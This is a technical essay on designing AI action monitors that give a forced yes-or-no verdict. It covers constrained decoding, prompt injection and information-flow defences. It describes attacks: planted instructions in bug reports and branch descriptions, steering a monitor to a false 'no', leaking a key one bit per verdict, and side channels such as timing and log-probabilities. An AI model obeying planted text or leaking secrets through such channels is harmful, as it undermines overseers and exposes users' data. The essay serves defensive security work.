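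A hardware fault can also produce NaN. In *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026) introduced errors into GPU matrix multiplications during training, and some of the errors spread NaN through the model. A monitor relies on the same kind of multiplication, so the direction of the consumer's threshold test could determine whether an action is held or released after such a fault.

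Other faults produce a wrong but normal-looking number, which no parser can catch. One protection is to run the monitor on two separate machines and allow an action only if both return "no". Saltzer and Schroeder recommend this kind of arrangement, which they call "separation of privilege", and compare it to a bank's safe-deposit box that needs two keys. If each machine independently turned a "yes" into a "no" once in a billion verdicts, both would do so on the same action about once in 10¹⁸. Two copies of the same model would still share its errors of judgment.

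## What does forcing a yes or no do to the answer?

A mask keeps the ratio between the probabilities of "yes" and "no" but discards how much probability the model gave to everything else. Even if the model would have written something other than a verdict without the mask, the consumer receives an ordinary "yes" or "no". When answers are longer than one token, masking can also change which valid answer is most likely.

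### Dividing by the allowed mass

The allowed mass, α, is the total probability that the unrestricted model gave to the permitted tokens. For a two-word monitor,

α = p("yes") + p("no")

After the mask, the two permitted tokens share all the probability, so softmax in effect divides each one by α:

q("yes") = p("yes") / α

q("no") = p("no") / α

KL divergence measures how far this moves the distribution. It is the average of ln(q/p), weighted by how often the masked model produces each token. Every permitted token has the same ratio, 1/α, and the forbidden tokens have no weight, so the average reduces to one term:

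KL(q‖p) = Σ qᵢ ln(qᵢ/pᵢ) = ln(1/α) = −ln α

The distortion depends on α, the total probability the model gave the permitted tokens before the mask was applied. Reddy, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs*, call this the "feasible mass". The distortion is 0 when α is 1, and it grows by about 2.3 each time α falls by a factor of ten. Reddy and colleagues show that no other distribution over the permitted tokens diverges less from the original, so by this measure a mask is the least distorting way to enforce a restriction.

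The table shows two monitors that look identical after masking.

| What the model was about to write | "yes" | "no" | Other tokens | α | Distortion | "yes" and "no" after the mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost always something else | 0.0001 | 0.0003 | 0.9996 | 0.0004 | 7.8 | 25% and 75% |
| Usually a verdict | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.22 | 25% and 75% |

At temperature zero, both monitors answer "no" and both commands run. The consumer cannot tell the two cases apart, even if it also receives the masked probabilities.

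Without a mask, the first monitor would fail visibly. Suppose it samples one token for each of 10,000 commands, and a strict parser lets a command run only if the token is exactly "no". About three commands would run, and the log would show 9,996 replies that were neither "yes" nor "no". With the mask, about 7,500 commands would run, and the log would hide the model's failure to answer because every reply would be a valid verdict.

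A "no" that the model considered very unlikely may not be a judgment about the command, because the token's probability includes every answer that starts with it, such as "no idea". *GrammarRL* (Tuccio, Furnari and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that puts most of its probability on "great" and "huge", which the grammar forbids. The model has to choose among unlikely tokens, so it picks "real" and ends up with "real disaster", when the correct valid answer was "major success".

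### Logging α

A developer can detect many silent verdicts by recording α before the mask removes the other tokens. The probabilities must be computed over the full vocabulary. If the server returns only the 20 most likely tokens and both verdicts are among them, their probabilities sum to α. If one is missing, the sum underestimates α, which errs toward holding the action.

A simpler rule lets an action pass only if the unmasked probability of "no" is above a threshold such as 0.5. This rule holds the first command in the table, where "no" has a probability of 0.0003, and passes the second, where it has 0.6. It also holds the action if the probability is NaN. Tuccio and colleagues use unmasked probabilities for a similar reason when they score outputs during training. After renormalization, a valid answer to which the model gave a very low probability can still look probable.

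α can be low even when the model's judgement of the command is clear. If the model gives "Yes" 0.95, "yes" 0.01 and "no" 0.03, and the designer permits only the lower-case words, α is 0.04. The mask then makes "no" three times as likely as "yes", although the model strongly favoured "Yes". Holding the action is right in this case, but adding "Yes" to the allowed set is a better fix.

The prompt format can have an even larger effect. *Repair, Not Improvement* (Lee, 2026) tested small Qwen3 models that had to name one of ten tools or answer "None". With plain text prompts in English, the 4-billion-parameter model gave forbidden first tokens a median probability of 0.268. With a chat template, the median rose to 0.991, so the typical α fell from about 0.73 to 0.01. Yet the share of unreadable answers also fell, from 9.2% to 0.5%. With the template, models tended to repeat the cue "tool:" before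 answering. A monitor that did the same would trigger an alarm on nearly every command.

Designers can avoid this by writing the start of the answer themselves. In *Reasoning's Razor*, Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) ended the prompt with an unfinished JSON field, so that the next token would naturally be the label. The probabilities of the two labels then typically summed to nearly 1. Once α is close to 1 on ordinary commands, a sudden drop is informative, and the developer can set a threshold from values seen in normal use.

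Lee's results suggest that low values of α begin to matter below about 0.52, at least in that task. This corresponds to a probability of 0.48 on forbidden tokens. In an exploratory analysis, that probability did not predict the harm from masking when it was below 0.48, but predicted it strongly above. The interval around the 0.48 estimate was wide, from 0.32 to 0.52, and a monitor that judges shell commands may behave differently.

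Logging α has two limits. The probabilities it requires are not always available, for example from GPT-6 models with reasoning on. Also, a monitor that confidently misjudges a command may give "no" a probability of 0.99, so α is close to 1 and the check does not catch the error.

### Why longer formats distort more

With a one-token verdict, the mask divides both words by the same α. The result is exactly the distribution the model would produce if someone sampled its first token repeatedly and discarded everything except "yes" and "no". For a longer answer, the engine masks and divides at every step, and the divisor depends on the text so far. The probability of a complete string z becomes

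q(z) = p(z) / (α₁ × α₂ × … × α_T)

Two valid strings can have different products in the denominator, so masking can change their relative probabilities.

In an example from *The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a model writes five binary digits, with 0 and 1 equally likely at every step, so each of the 32 strings has probability 1/32. The grammar allows "00000" and all 16 strings that begin with 1. Sampling whole strings and discarding the invalid ones would give each of the 17 valid strings probability 1/17.

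Masking instead gives "00000" a probability of 1/2. Both digits are valid at the first step, so α is 1 and the model starts with 0 half the time. After a 0, only further zeros are valid, so α is 1/2 at each of the four remaining steps, and the product of the α values is 1/16. Dividing the string's original probability of 1/32 by 1/16 gives 1/2. The other 16 strings keep 1/32 each.

The mask checks whether a token can lead to a valid string, but not how likely the model is to write one. Starting with 0 was a poor choice because only one in 16 continuations would have been valid.

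The same thing can happen in a monitor whose grammar permits "yes" or "no" followed by the end-of-output token. Suppose the model starts with each word half the time. It stops after "yes" with probability 0.9 but after "no" with probability 0.1, because it usually follows "no" with a condition, such as "no, provided the user has a backup".

| Answer | Starts with it | Then stops | Complete answer | Share of valid answers | Share after masking |
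|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "yes" | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.45 | 90% | 50% |
| "no" | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 10% | 50% |

Without the mask, 90% of the model's valid answers are "yes", but with it, half of the answers are "no" because the mask cuts off the conditions the model would have added.

A monitor limited to one token also gives 50% here. It reproduces the first token's probabilities accurately, but it has no information about how the sentence would have continued. The α at the first step is 1, so logging it would not reveal the problem. To detect it, the developer would have to run the model one more step and check how likely it was to stop after "no". A prompt that makes the model unlikely to add conditions to its answer, or a separate step for reasoning, deals with the cause.

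In principle, an engine could correct the distortion by multiplying each permitted token's probability by the chance that the model would then finish with a valid string. In the binary example, the factors are 1/16 for 0 and 1 for 1, which changes the first step from an even split to 1/17 and 16/17. Calculating these chances exactly is impractical for real grammars, so Özgü and colleagues train a small model to estimate them from the checker's internal state. Averaged over their test grammars, the fuller versions of this method cut the divergence from the correct distribution to between a fifth and a quarter of its level under masking alone, and took at most 1.25 times as long. The method only reweights tokens that the mask permits, so the output stays valid.

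### Valid format, wrong content

*Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* (Chavan, 2026) measured format and content separately. It tested five models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 14 tasks, such as extracting prices from a receipt or calling a function. Each model ran without constraints, with Outlines, and with XGrammar. Both engines raised the share of validly formatted outputs to 100% for every model. The table shows the content scores, where 1 is perfect.

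| Model | Valid without constraints | Content without constraints | Content with Outlines | Content with XGrammar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 92.9% | 0.871 | 0.929 | 0.943 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 78.6% | 0.771 | 0.929 | 0.986 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 78.6% | 0.777 | 0.991 | 0.991 |
| Phi-4-mini | 92.9% | 0.929 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| Qwen3-4B | 100% | 1.000 | 0.999 | 1.000 |

The constraints helped most when a model knew the answer but wrote it in the wrong form. On the receipt task, two models wrote prices as text instead of numbers. When the grammar forced them to write numbers, the numbers were right, and their scores went from 0 to 1.

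The constraints did not help when the model misunderstood the task. One prompt required function calls for both a web search and an email. Qwen3-0.6B made only the search call, with or without a grammar, because the format accepted a single call. Llama-3.2-1B made both calls under XGrammar and got full marks, but the body of its email was "1. 2. 3. 4. 5." Chavan calls this a "hollow rescue". With only 14 tasks, one failure changes the validity rate by seven percentage points, so the study is better evidence of the kinds of failure than of their frequency.

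Li, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *XGrammar-2*, found a similar pattern on a larger benchmark of function calls. They report that with the grammar, every call had a valid format and many more calls were correct than without it. The last two columns show the gap between the valid-format rate and the correct rate, which is roughly the share of calls that were well-formed but wrong.

| Model | Correct without grammar | Correct with grammar | Valid without grammar | Gap without grammar | Gap with grammar |
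|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 6.07% | 32.84% | 22.07% | 16 points | 67 points |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 33.12% | 77.75% | 40.70% | 8 points | 22 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 59.48% | 80.93% | 66.95% | 7 points | 19 points |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 45.60% | 86.41% | 51.94% | 6 points | 14 points |

This is a clear improvement for someone who wants working function calls. A malformed call fails anyway, so replacing it with a well-formed one can only raise the number of successes. For a monitor, the last column matters more, because most of the smallest model's visible failures became well-formed errors, which a parser cannot detect.

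### Do constraints make the answer worse?

Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) argue in *Constrained Decoding: Harmful or Beneficial?* that masking does not make a correct answer less likely, provided the prompt, the expected format and any reasoning before the answer stay the same. In their proof, if the correct answer is valid, masking divides its probability by values of α no larger than 1, so its probability rises or stays the same.

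Their experiments mostly support this. One task asked models to join the last letters of four names. A model first reasoned freely, and a second step extracted the answer. Restricting the second step's output to exactly four letters raised the accuracy of Qwen3-1.7B from 60.7% to 66.1% and of Qwen3.5-9B from 86.8% to 89.9%. Constraining the reasoning itself had mixed effects. Forcing models to begin with "Let's think step by step" generally helped, but it reduced one model's accuracy on competition mathematics by 6.6%.

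The proof counts an answer as wrong if no program can extract it. This is reasonable for a mathematics test, but a monitor with a strict parser holds the action when the reply is unreadable, which is correct if the action is harmful. Suppose the first monitor in the table at the start of this section is judging a dangerous command. Masking raises the probability of the correct "yes" from 0.0001 to 0.25, as the proof predicts, but it also raises the probability of a false "no" from 0.0003 to 0.75. Accuracy as Nguyen and colleagues define it rises by a factor of 2,500, and so does the chance that the monitor lets the dangerous command run.

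Reddy and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion about accuracy. They tested six models on a set of mathematics problems. Describing a JSON format in the prompt lowered accuracy by 0.2 to 5.2 percentage points, and enforcing the format with a mask lowered accuracy by a further 9 to 28 points. The largest model, with 14 billion parameters, scored 76.0% with a plain prompt, 70.8% with the format in the prompt and 47.6% with the mask.

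The two results are easier to reconcile if the mask also kept the model from reasoning before it answered. In Reddy and colleagues' worked example, the JSON object has only one field, for the final answer, so a masked model has to answer immediately, whereas an unmasked model can write out its working first. Nguyen and colleagues hold the reasoning fixed in their proof and let models reason in their experiments. A mask may therefore do little harm if it applies only to the final answer, but it can do a lot if it applies from the first token.

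Lee separated these effects for the choice between naming a tool and answering "None". Lee used the same prompt for a free answer of up to 256 tokens, an answer cut off at the end of the first line, and a one-line answer restricted to the ten tools and "None". For the smallest model in Korean, cutting the answer short reduced accuracy on the "None" questions by 20.0 points, and adding the restriction raised it by 19.5. Comparing only the free and restricted answers would have shown almost no effect.

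Across the models, the restriction turned 698 wrong "None" answers into correct ones, most of which (545) had contained no readable answer. None of these had been a correct decision that the scoring rule rejected because of its form.

The restriction also changed which of the permitted answers the models favoured. In all six combinations of model and language, models named the right tool more often when restricted than when answering freely, but their accuracy on the "None" questions fell clearly in four of the six. In the worst case, the smallest model in English, it fell from 65.0% to 35.5%, even though "None" was always a permitted answer. *The Format Tax*, an earlier paper by a different group, found that asking for a format in the prompt lowered scores by 3.9 points on average and that enforcing it lowered them by only another 1.6, but it excluded function calling.

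Replacing a monitor's written replies with a forced yes or no could cause a similar shift toward "no". Total accuracy might hide this shift, so designers should measure missed dangerous actions and unnecessary holds separately, before and after the change.

### Drafting before the mask

α depends on the text that comes before the answer, so a designer can raise it without changing the model or the format. Reddy and colleagues do this with draft-conditioned constrained decoding. The model first writes a free draft. It then writes the final answer under the mask, with the draft in its context.

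In one example, the model had to solve 3(2x − 1) = 81 and return a JSON object with the answer. When it had to start with the JSON, α was near zero for the early tokens, and the model answered 27, which is the value of 2x − 1, with probability 0.46. When it wrote a draft first, it gave the correct answer, 14, with probability close to 1.

Averaged over six models and four sets of mathematics and logic problems, drafting raised the share of answers that were both valid and correct from 32.9% to 43.5%. It beat ordinary constrained decoding in every combination, though by very different amounts:

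| Model size and test | Mask only | Draft, then mask |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion, school mathematics | 15.24% | 39.04% |
| 1.5 billion, school mathematics | 49.36% | 73.92% |
| 8 billion, school mathematics | 80.89% | 83.02% |
| 14 billion, school mathematics | 86.43% | 95.15% |
| 14 billion, harder mathematics | 47.60% | 58.60% |

The two-request monitor described earlier, which reasons freely in a draft and then gives a one-token verdict, works in the same way. The draft should bring α close to 1, so the mask changes little. But a high α shows only that the model is likely to answer in the right format. If the draft contains a mistake, or repeats a false claim from the text under review, the verdict will probably follow it.

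Training can have a similar effect without a draft. Tuccio and colleagues reward a model for valid answers to which an unmodified copy assigns high probability and from which the copy can reconstruct the input. On three tasks, including classifying scientific texts, this improved on ordinary constrained decoding by an average of 9.8 points, with no extra computation when the model runs.

### Reasoning first or answering at once

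In most tests of models as judges, they do better when they reason before giving a verdict. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) compared small Qwen3 models with reasoning on and off. With reasoning on, they were about 10 percentage points more accurate and used less than twice the computation. Adding worked examples with reasoning off brought only modest gains and used more than eight times the computation.

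The benefit of reasoning varies with the task and the model. In *Reasoning Is Not Free* (2026), the gains were largest on questions that required a lot of reasoning and smaller for larger models, which already judged well without it. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found that most judges became less consistent when they had to give a verdict without an explanation. On hard comparisons, however, top models such as DeepSeek-V3 stayed as consistent or improved, while the consistency of the weaker Qwen3-30B worsened by 52%.

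Chegini and colleagues found an exception in safety classification, the task closest to a monitor's. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to label text as safe or unsafe and compared its verdicts with and without reasoning. Reasoning improved overall accuracy, but when they set the threshold so that the model flagged at most 1% of safe texts, it caught 13.8% of unsafe texts with reasoning and 40.0% without.

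Reasoning made the model overconfident, including when it was wrong. In one example, an untrained version of the model raised its probability that a harmless text was unsafe from 9% to 99% as it reasoned. Many mistakes scored near 100%, so a stricter threshold cannot separate them from the correct answers. Scores without reasoning were more moderate, so the threshold worked better on them.

The choice therefore depends on how many unnecessary holds a designer can accept. At the default threshold of 0.5, the reasoning model caught 76.9% of unsafe texts but also flagged 15.3% of safe ones. If the same rate applied to an agent's actions, the monitor would hold about 31 of 200 harmless actions in a session. At a false-positive rate of 1%, it would hold two, but it would miss most of the dangerous actions in either mode.

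Chegini and colleagues also tested averaging the scores from the two modes on a related task, detecting answers that a source document does not support. On questions about COVID-19, with the same 1% limit on false alarms, one model caught 26.6% of unsupported answers without reasoning, 70.6% with reasoning and 79.2% with the average. The scores have to come from the probabilities of the label tokens. In the safety tests, without reasoning and at the 1% limit, the same model caught 30.6% of unsafe texts using token probabilities, but 10.0% when it stated its confidence as a number from 0 to 100.

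Averaging requires the monitor to reason about every action, which takes time and money. Claude Code's two-stage monitor avoids most of this time and expense, but if the first stage wrongly clears a dangerous action, the action runs without any reasoning about it.

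## What can still pass through a yes or no?

An attacker who takes control of a monitor cannot use a "yes" or "no" verdict to give the agent new instructions. Each verdict can still carry up to one bit of information, and it still decides whether an action runs. Explanations, scores and response times can carry much more information than the verdict.

### How prompt injection works

A language model receives its instructions and the data it works on as a single text, so an attacker who can write part of the data can put instructions there. In an example from *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025), a bug report describes an insecure hash function and then contains an instruction to create a file called backdoor.py. The model decides to create the file before it fixes the bug.

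A monitor has the same weakness, because it reads text that outsiders may have written. Suppose an attacker writes a branch description in the earlier example, claiming that the user has approved the deletion, asking the monitor to call it safe, and saying that the agent should send its access token to a certain address. A monitor that writes free text may repeat the request for the token, and the agent may follow it. If the monitor can only return "yes" or "no", the attacker may still get a false "no", but the request for the token cannot reach the agent through the monitor.

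This works because the designer fixes the meanings of "yes" and "no" in advance, and the consumer never treats the reply as a request. If the agent also learns the outcome, it reads one of two messages the designer wrote.

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to an agent that collects a month's invoices and emails them to an accounting department. A separate model reads each file and returns only a Boolean (true or false) to show whether the file contains an invoice. The most a malicious file can do is cause the model to mark it as an invoice, which its author could also achieve by writing a real one. But if the model that writes the email reads the full text of the chosen files, the planted instructions still reach it.

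### Letting only certain types through

Some designers divide an agent's work between two models. A privileged model chooses actions and never reads untrusted text, while a quarantined model reads untrusted text but has no tools. Simon Willison proposed this arrangement for language models in 2023. It is a form of privilege separation, an older operating systems technique that isolates the powerful part of a program from the parts that handle outside data.

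In the strict version, the privileged model receives no information from the untrusted text. It can pass on the quarantined model's output in a sealed variable, but it cannot read the contents. This is enough for an agent that summarizes emails for its user, but not for one that fixes bugs, because the privileged model would have to choose a fix without seeing a description of the bug.

Jacob and colleagues relax the rule by letting four types of value reach the privileged model: integers, floating-point numbers, Booleans, and choices from a fixed list that the designer has checked. The quarantined model can return several of these values together. The provider's structured-output feature enforces the format, so the protection depends on the kind of grammar engine described earlier.

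They built three agents this way:

- **Shopping.** The quarantined model turns each customer review into two integers from 0 to 10, one for how strongly it supports the product and one for how relevant it is. The privileged model sees the medians and the number of reviews.
- **Scheduling.** The quarantined model reads the email thread and returns a list of time slots, which the privileged model compares with the user's calendar.
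- **Bug fixing.** The quarantined model returns a bug category, file numbers, line numbers and a few similar values. Another model writes three repair plans from these values, and a judge that has read the bug report returns only the number of the best plan.

The attacks were a review claiming that the product was a banned substance, an email asking for the user's calendar data, and a bug report asking for an unrelated file.

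| Agent | Model | Tasks completed, undefended | Tasks completed, defended | Attacks that worked, undefended | Attacks that worked, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | GPT-4o | 21.8% | 22.4% | 31.7% | 0% |
| Scheduling | GPT-4o | 90.0% | 91.0% | 63.0% | 0% |
| Bug fixing | GPT-5.2 | 68.3% | 45.0% | 98.9% | 0% |

The defense did not reduce the first two agents' performance, but the bug-fixing agent solved about a third fewer problems. Jacob and colleagues attribute the drop to the importance of the written description in real bug reports, and they expect stronger models to do better.

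Their guarantee covers only injected instructions. They exclude attacks that mislead a model with false information from their threat model, and acknowledge that an attacker could get the quarantined model to return irrelevant values. For example, a planted comment might direct the bug-fixing agent to the wrong file. For a monitor, this leaves out the main danger, because a false "no" is such a misleading value.

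The claim that numbers cannot carry instructions is also more convincing for small ranges than for unlimited ones. At eight bits a letter, a ten-letter message takes 80 bits and fits into one 25-digit integer. The privileged model would have to decode the number unprompted, which is unlikely, but the integer type alone does not prevent it. Jacob and colleagues limit the length of lists to prevent decoding attacks, and a range such as 0 to 10 gives the same protection for a single integer.

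### Accepting one untrusted bit

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) ranks data types by how much information they can carry. Its system, FIDES, labels the data an agent handles according to whether it comes from a trusted source and who may read it. Anything the agent computes from untrusted data is also untrusted. A policy can then block a consequential action, such as sending an email, if untrusted data influenced the decision to take it.

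FIDES can include the type of a value in its label. In the order below, each type can carry no more information than the one to its right:

bool ⊑ enum["a", "b", "c"] ⊑ string

A policy may allow an untrusted Boolean where it would block an untrusted string, because the Boolean limits the influence of untrusted data to one bit.

In one example, a user asks an agent to read three emails and create a calendar event if any of them requests a meeting. A quarantined model reads the emails and returns only true or false. If the answer is true, a second query extracts the date, time and participants into a sealed variable, which the agent passes to the calendar without reading it. An attacker whose email triggers "true" can therefore also write the event's details, because the one-bit limit applies to the information that reaches the agent's planning model, not to the data sent to the calendar.

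Costa and colleagues say that a Boolean on its own is "unlikely" to lead to a prompt injection attack, which is weaker than saying it cannot. In their tests on AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks and attacks for agents, 152 attacks succeeded against a basic agent without policies, and none succeeded against FIDES with its policies on. This is good evidence for the labels and policies, but it does not test the rule for Booleans because the tests left out constrained decoding.

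### When the choice of action reveals a secret

Costa and colleagues prove that their method can enforce explicit secrecy. This means that a fixed sequence of tool calls has the same effect on the public parts of any two databases that differ only in their secret parts, so no call in the sequence copies a secret into public data.

The theorem does not cover indirect flows, in which an agent's choice of tool calls reveals information. Suppose an agent calls one public tool if a secret bit is 1 and another if it is 0. Neither call contains the secret, but anyone who sees which tool ran can work it out. Timing and the length of network packets are also outside the model. Costa and colleagues accept these gaps because a property that covered indirect flows would essentially forbid an agent from writing anything public after reading a secret.

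A monitor's verdict creates an indirect flow whenever it depends on something secret, and explicit secrecy permits such flows. If a monitor holds web requests only when the agent's history contains a certain password, each request that arrives reveals something about the history to the website, even if the request itself contains nothing private.

### How many bits a verdict carries

An output with n possible values can carry at most log₂ n bits. This maximum, called its capacity, assumes that the sender controls the output and the receiver knows the code.

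| Output | Possible values | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| One verdict | 2 | 1 bit |
| One verdict, if the receiver can also recognize an error | 3 | 1.6 bits |
| A choice from ten categories | 10 | 3.3 bits |
| A score from 0 to 1, rounded to two decimal places | 101 | 6.7 bits |
| A 32-bit score | 2³² | 32 bits |
| 1,000 verdicts | 2¹⁰⁰⁰ | 1,000 bits, or 125 bytes |

A 32-bit score that always lies between 0 and 1 can carry about 30 bits, because only about a quarter of all fp32 values are in that range. Rounding the score to two decimal places removes most of this capacity and usually has little effect on whether it crosses a threshold.

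A verdict carries less on average when one answer is rare. If "yes" comes with probability p, independently each time, the average information per verdict is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

At p = 0.01, this is about 0.066 + 0.014, or 0.08 bits. A thousand such verdicts carry about 81 bits, or ten bytes.

An attacker who controls the monitor can exceed the lower figure by making "yes" as common as "no", which sends a full bit with each verdict. But operators could notice the change. If they investigated whenever more than 1% of verdicts were "yes", the attacker would have to send information much more slowly to avoid an investigation.

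For example, suppose a monitor has seen a 256-bit encryption key and follows a planted instruction to reveal it, one bit per verdict. The agent keeps sending requests to the attacker's website, and the attacker records which ones arrive. Leaking the whole key takes 256 verdicts, spread over two sessions of 200 actions each. If only 1% of verdicts are "yes", it takes about 3,200 verdicts, or 16 sessions. A small capacity can therefore delay a leak without preventing it.

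Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, describe a similar repeated leak in CaMeL, a defense that separates trusted planning from untrusted data. CaMeL tracks secrets inside an interpreter, but an ordinary retry loop runs outside it. Whether the security policy blocks an attempt can depend on a secret, and the loop can use the result in its next attempt. Each yes-or-no result can halve the range of possible values, so 20 would be enough to find a bank balance below about a million dollars to the nearest dollar.

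### Channels beside the verdict

The one-bit limit holds only if the receiver gets nothing except the verdict. Many monitors produce other outputs that an agent, a user or an outside server may be able to observe.

**Reasoning and explanations** can carry by far the most information. One token from a vocabulary of 100,000 can carry up to 16.6 bits, so a 60-token explanation can carry about as much as 1,000 yes-or-no verdicts. It can also contain a planted instruction in plain words. Operators need this text to investigate mistakes, so the software should log it, but only where the agent cannot read it. The instruction could still reach another language model that later summarizes the log.

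**Log-probabilities** are the logarithms of the probabilities the model assigned to each token. If a service returns them for the 20 most likely tokens at 32 bits each, the numbers alone can carry up to 640 bits, and the list of tokens adds more. The consumer can still use α, the total probability of the permitted words, to decide whether to hold an action, as long as it does not pass α to the agent.

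**Response time** can reveal how the monitor reached its verdict. In a two-stage monitor like Claude Code's, an action that reaches the second stage takes longer, so an agent that measures the delay can tell that the first stage answered "yes" even if the final verdict is "no". If an observer can distinguish 16 delays, the delay can carry up to four more bits. Releasing every verdict after a fixed delay closes this channel, but then every action has to wait as long as the slowest permitted check.

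**Error messages and visible refusals** can reveal why a hold occurred. If the consumer tells the agent whether a timeout, a malformed reply or a genuine "yes" caused the hold, the agent receives more information than the verdict alone carries. The agent should see the same message for every hold, while the operator's log records the cause.

### Relabeling untrusted data as trusted

Garby and colleagues argue that the FIDES rule for Booleans is hard to audit. When a policy accepts an untrusted Boolean, a reviewer cannot tell from that run whether the designer intended the exception or it is a leak. They propose instead LLMbda, a small programming language for agents in which every value carries a label. Every exception appears in the code as an explicit "endorse" command, which relabels an untrusted value as trusted.

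In their example, an agent answers emails. A quarantined model assigns each email to a category, which the agent uses as the subject of its reply. The sending tool accepts only trusted subjects, so the program endorses the category, but uses it only if it is on a fixed list of n categories. An attacker can change which of these categories appears, which gives at most log₂ n bits of influence, but cannot write a new subject.

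The program endorses a copy of the untrusted value, checks the copy against the list, and releases it only if it matches. Otherwise it returns the original value, which is still untrusted. The order matters because if the program checked the value first and endorsed it only when it was on the list, the decision to endorse would depend on untrusted data, and LLMbda would keep the result untrusted.

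Garby and colleagues proved two main security theorems in the proof assistant Lean. The first covers programs without endorsement. If two runs differ only in data that an observer is not allowed to see, the observer's results have the same probabilities in both, except for differences due to runs that never finish. For example, if each run fails to finish 1% of the time, the probability of any observable result can differ by at most one percentage point.

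The second theorem shows that endorsing untrusted data cannot expose secrets, whatever the attacker writes. It does not protect trusted actions from untrusted data, because the purpose of endorsement is to let that data influence them. Garby and colleagues leave a formal proof of the log₂ n limit to future work. The theorems compare only a program's final results, so they do not cover response times.

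In tests on AgentDojo's banking tasks, an agent written in LLMbda resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks. With the model Qwen3.7-plus, it completed 36 of 48 ordinary task runs with endorsement and 30 without, although the margins of error were wide. Many of the endorsed values were account numbers and amounts, which do not fit into a short fixed list, so the small-list rule suits a yes-or-no verdict much better than it suits most of the data a banking agent needs.

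### A two-way choice that leaks

Dongol (2026) proves in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* that a choice between two harmless messages can reveal a secret. The proofs, checked with the proof assistant Isabelle, compare a real agent with a reference agent whose model never obeys planted instructions. The agents are otherwise identical. Both follow the same plan and send every tool call through the same gate, a program that allows or denies calls by fixed rules. The real agent is secure if an attacker who can use it to tell two secrets apart could also do so with the reference agent, possibly by sending a different message.

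In the Tagged Branch case, an agent reads the user's private notes and an attacker's email, then asks a quarantined model a question about them. Depending on the answer, it sends the attacker a 1 or a 0. Both numbers are public constants, so a gate that blocks private data lets either through. But the attacker can write the email so that the model's answer leads the agent to send 1 exactly when the notes have a certain content. The attacker then learns one bit that the reference agent would never reveal. Dongol points out that this agent satisfies explicit secrecy, the property FIDES enforces.

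A blocked action can reveal just as much. In another case, the gate lets an agent fetch a newsletter but no other web page. A planted instruction makes the agent request the newsletter if a secret is 0 and a forbidden page otherwise. The attacker learns whether the secret is 0 by seeing whether a request went out.

Dongol also proves a positive result. An agent is secure in this sense if the gate withdraws every tool that a planted instruction could call as soon as the agent first reads untrusted text, and never gives those tools back. The theorem has several conditions that matter for a monitored agent:

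- Each planted instruction makes a single tool call, and the times at which the model obeys do not depend on secrets or on the gate's answers.
- The attacker cannot see denied calls or measure when steps happen.
- The agent fixes its plan before it reads any untrusted text.

A coding agent that chooses each command as it goes does not meet the last condition, and one that changes its behavior after the monitor holds an action may not meet the first. The work does not cover side channels, limits measured in bits, or hijacking, in which a planted instruction causes a harmful action, such as deleting someone's branches, without leaking anything.

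### One false "no" can release any action

Limiting how much a message can contain does not limit what the message can cause. The deletion command in the branch example may be hundreds of characters long, but the agent has already written it, perhaps after reading planted text itself, so the attacker needs only one more bit from the monitor, a "no".

The average information in a verdict can be especially misleading about how much harm it can do. In information theory, an outcome with probability p carries −log₂ p bits, so rare outcomes carry more. If a monitor answers "no" 99% of the time, a "yes" carries about 6.6 bits and a "no" only 0.014, but the "no" is the answer that can release a disastrous command.

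The damage a wrong verdict can do depends on which actions it can allow. In the invoice example, a wrong verdict lets the agent add one file to an email, while in the branch example it may let the agent delete a team's work. A designer can reduce the possible damage without changing the monitor. For instance, if the agent's account cannot delete protected branches, even a false "no" from the monitor cannot allow that deletion.

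The verdict should also apply to one exact action. Dongol compares two ways for a user to approve an email reply. In the first, each approval permits the next email, whatever it contains. If a planted instruction makes the model send private data first, that email uses up the approval and the gate blocks the reply the user wanted. In the second, the approval covers only the exact text of the reply. Dongol proves that, with this second method and under stated conditions on when the model obeys, the contents and order of the emails reveal nothing extra to the attacker. Timing can still reveal one fact, which is whether the private data matches the approved reply, because a planted attempt to send matching data succeeds early.

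A consumer can follow the same rule by running only the exact command that the monitor judged, and only once. If the command deletes every branch matching a pattern, someone may create another matching branch between the verdict and the deletion, so it is safer to expand the pattern first and ask the monitor about the full list of branches.

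## Is a wrong yes or no the only failure left, and can it be bounded?

A restricted monitor can still fail in four ways. Good engineering can deal with three of them, but any monitor can return a wrong verdict in the correct format. Testing can put an upper limit on how often that happens for inputs like those in the test, but the limit does not hold against an attacker who searches for exceptions. A proof that covers every input needs an exact definition of harm.

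- **Missing verdict.** The request times out, or a length limit or refusal replaces the answer. A consumer that treats this as "yes" holds the action.
- **Misread verdict.** The consumer swaps the labels or mishandles a value such as NaN. A strict parser and a startup test on two known commands catch most of these faults.
- **Open side channel.** An explanation, score or delay carries information that the verdict does not. Designers can withhold the text and fix the delay.
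- **Wrong verdict.** The monitor answers "no" to a harmful action or "yes" to a harmless one. This comes from the model's judgment, so none of the measures above prevents it.

### Honest errors and steered verdicts

A monitor can give a wrong verdict because it misjudges an ordinary action or because someone has shaped the content under review to mislead it. Tests can estimate how often it misjudges ordinary actions, but the rate of deliberately caused errors depends on how often an attacker can produce them.

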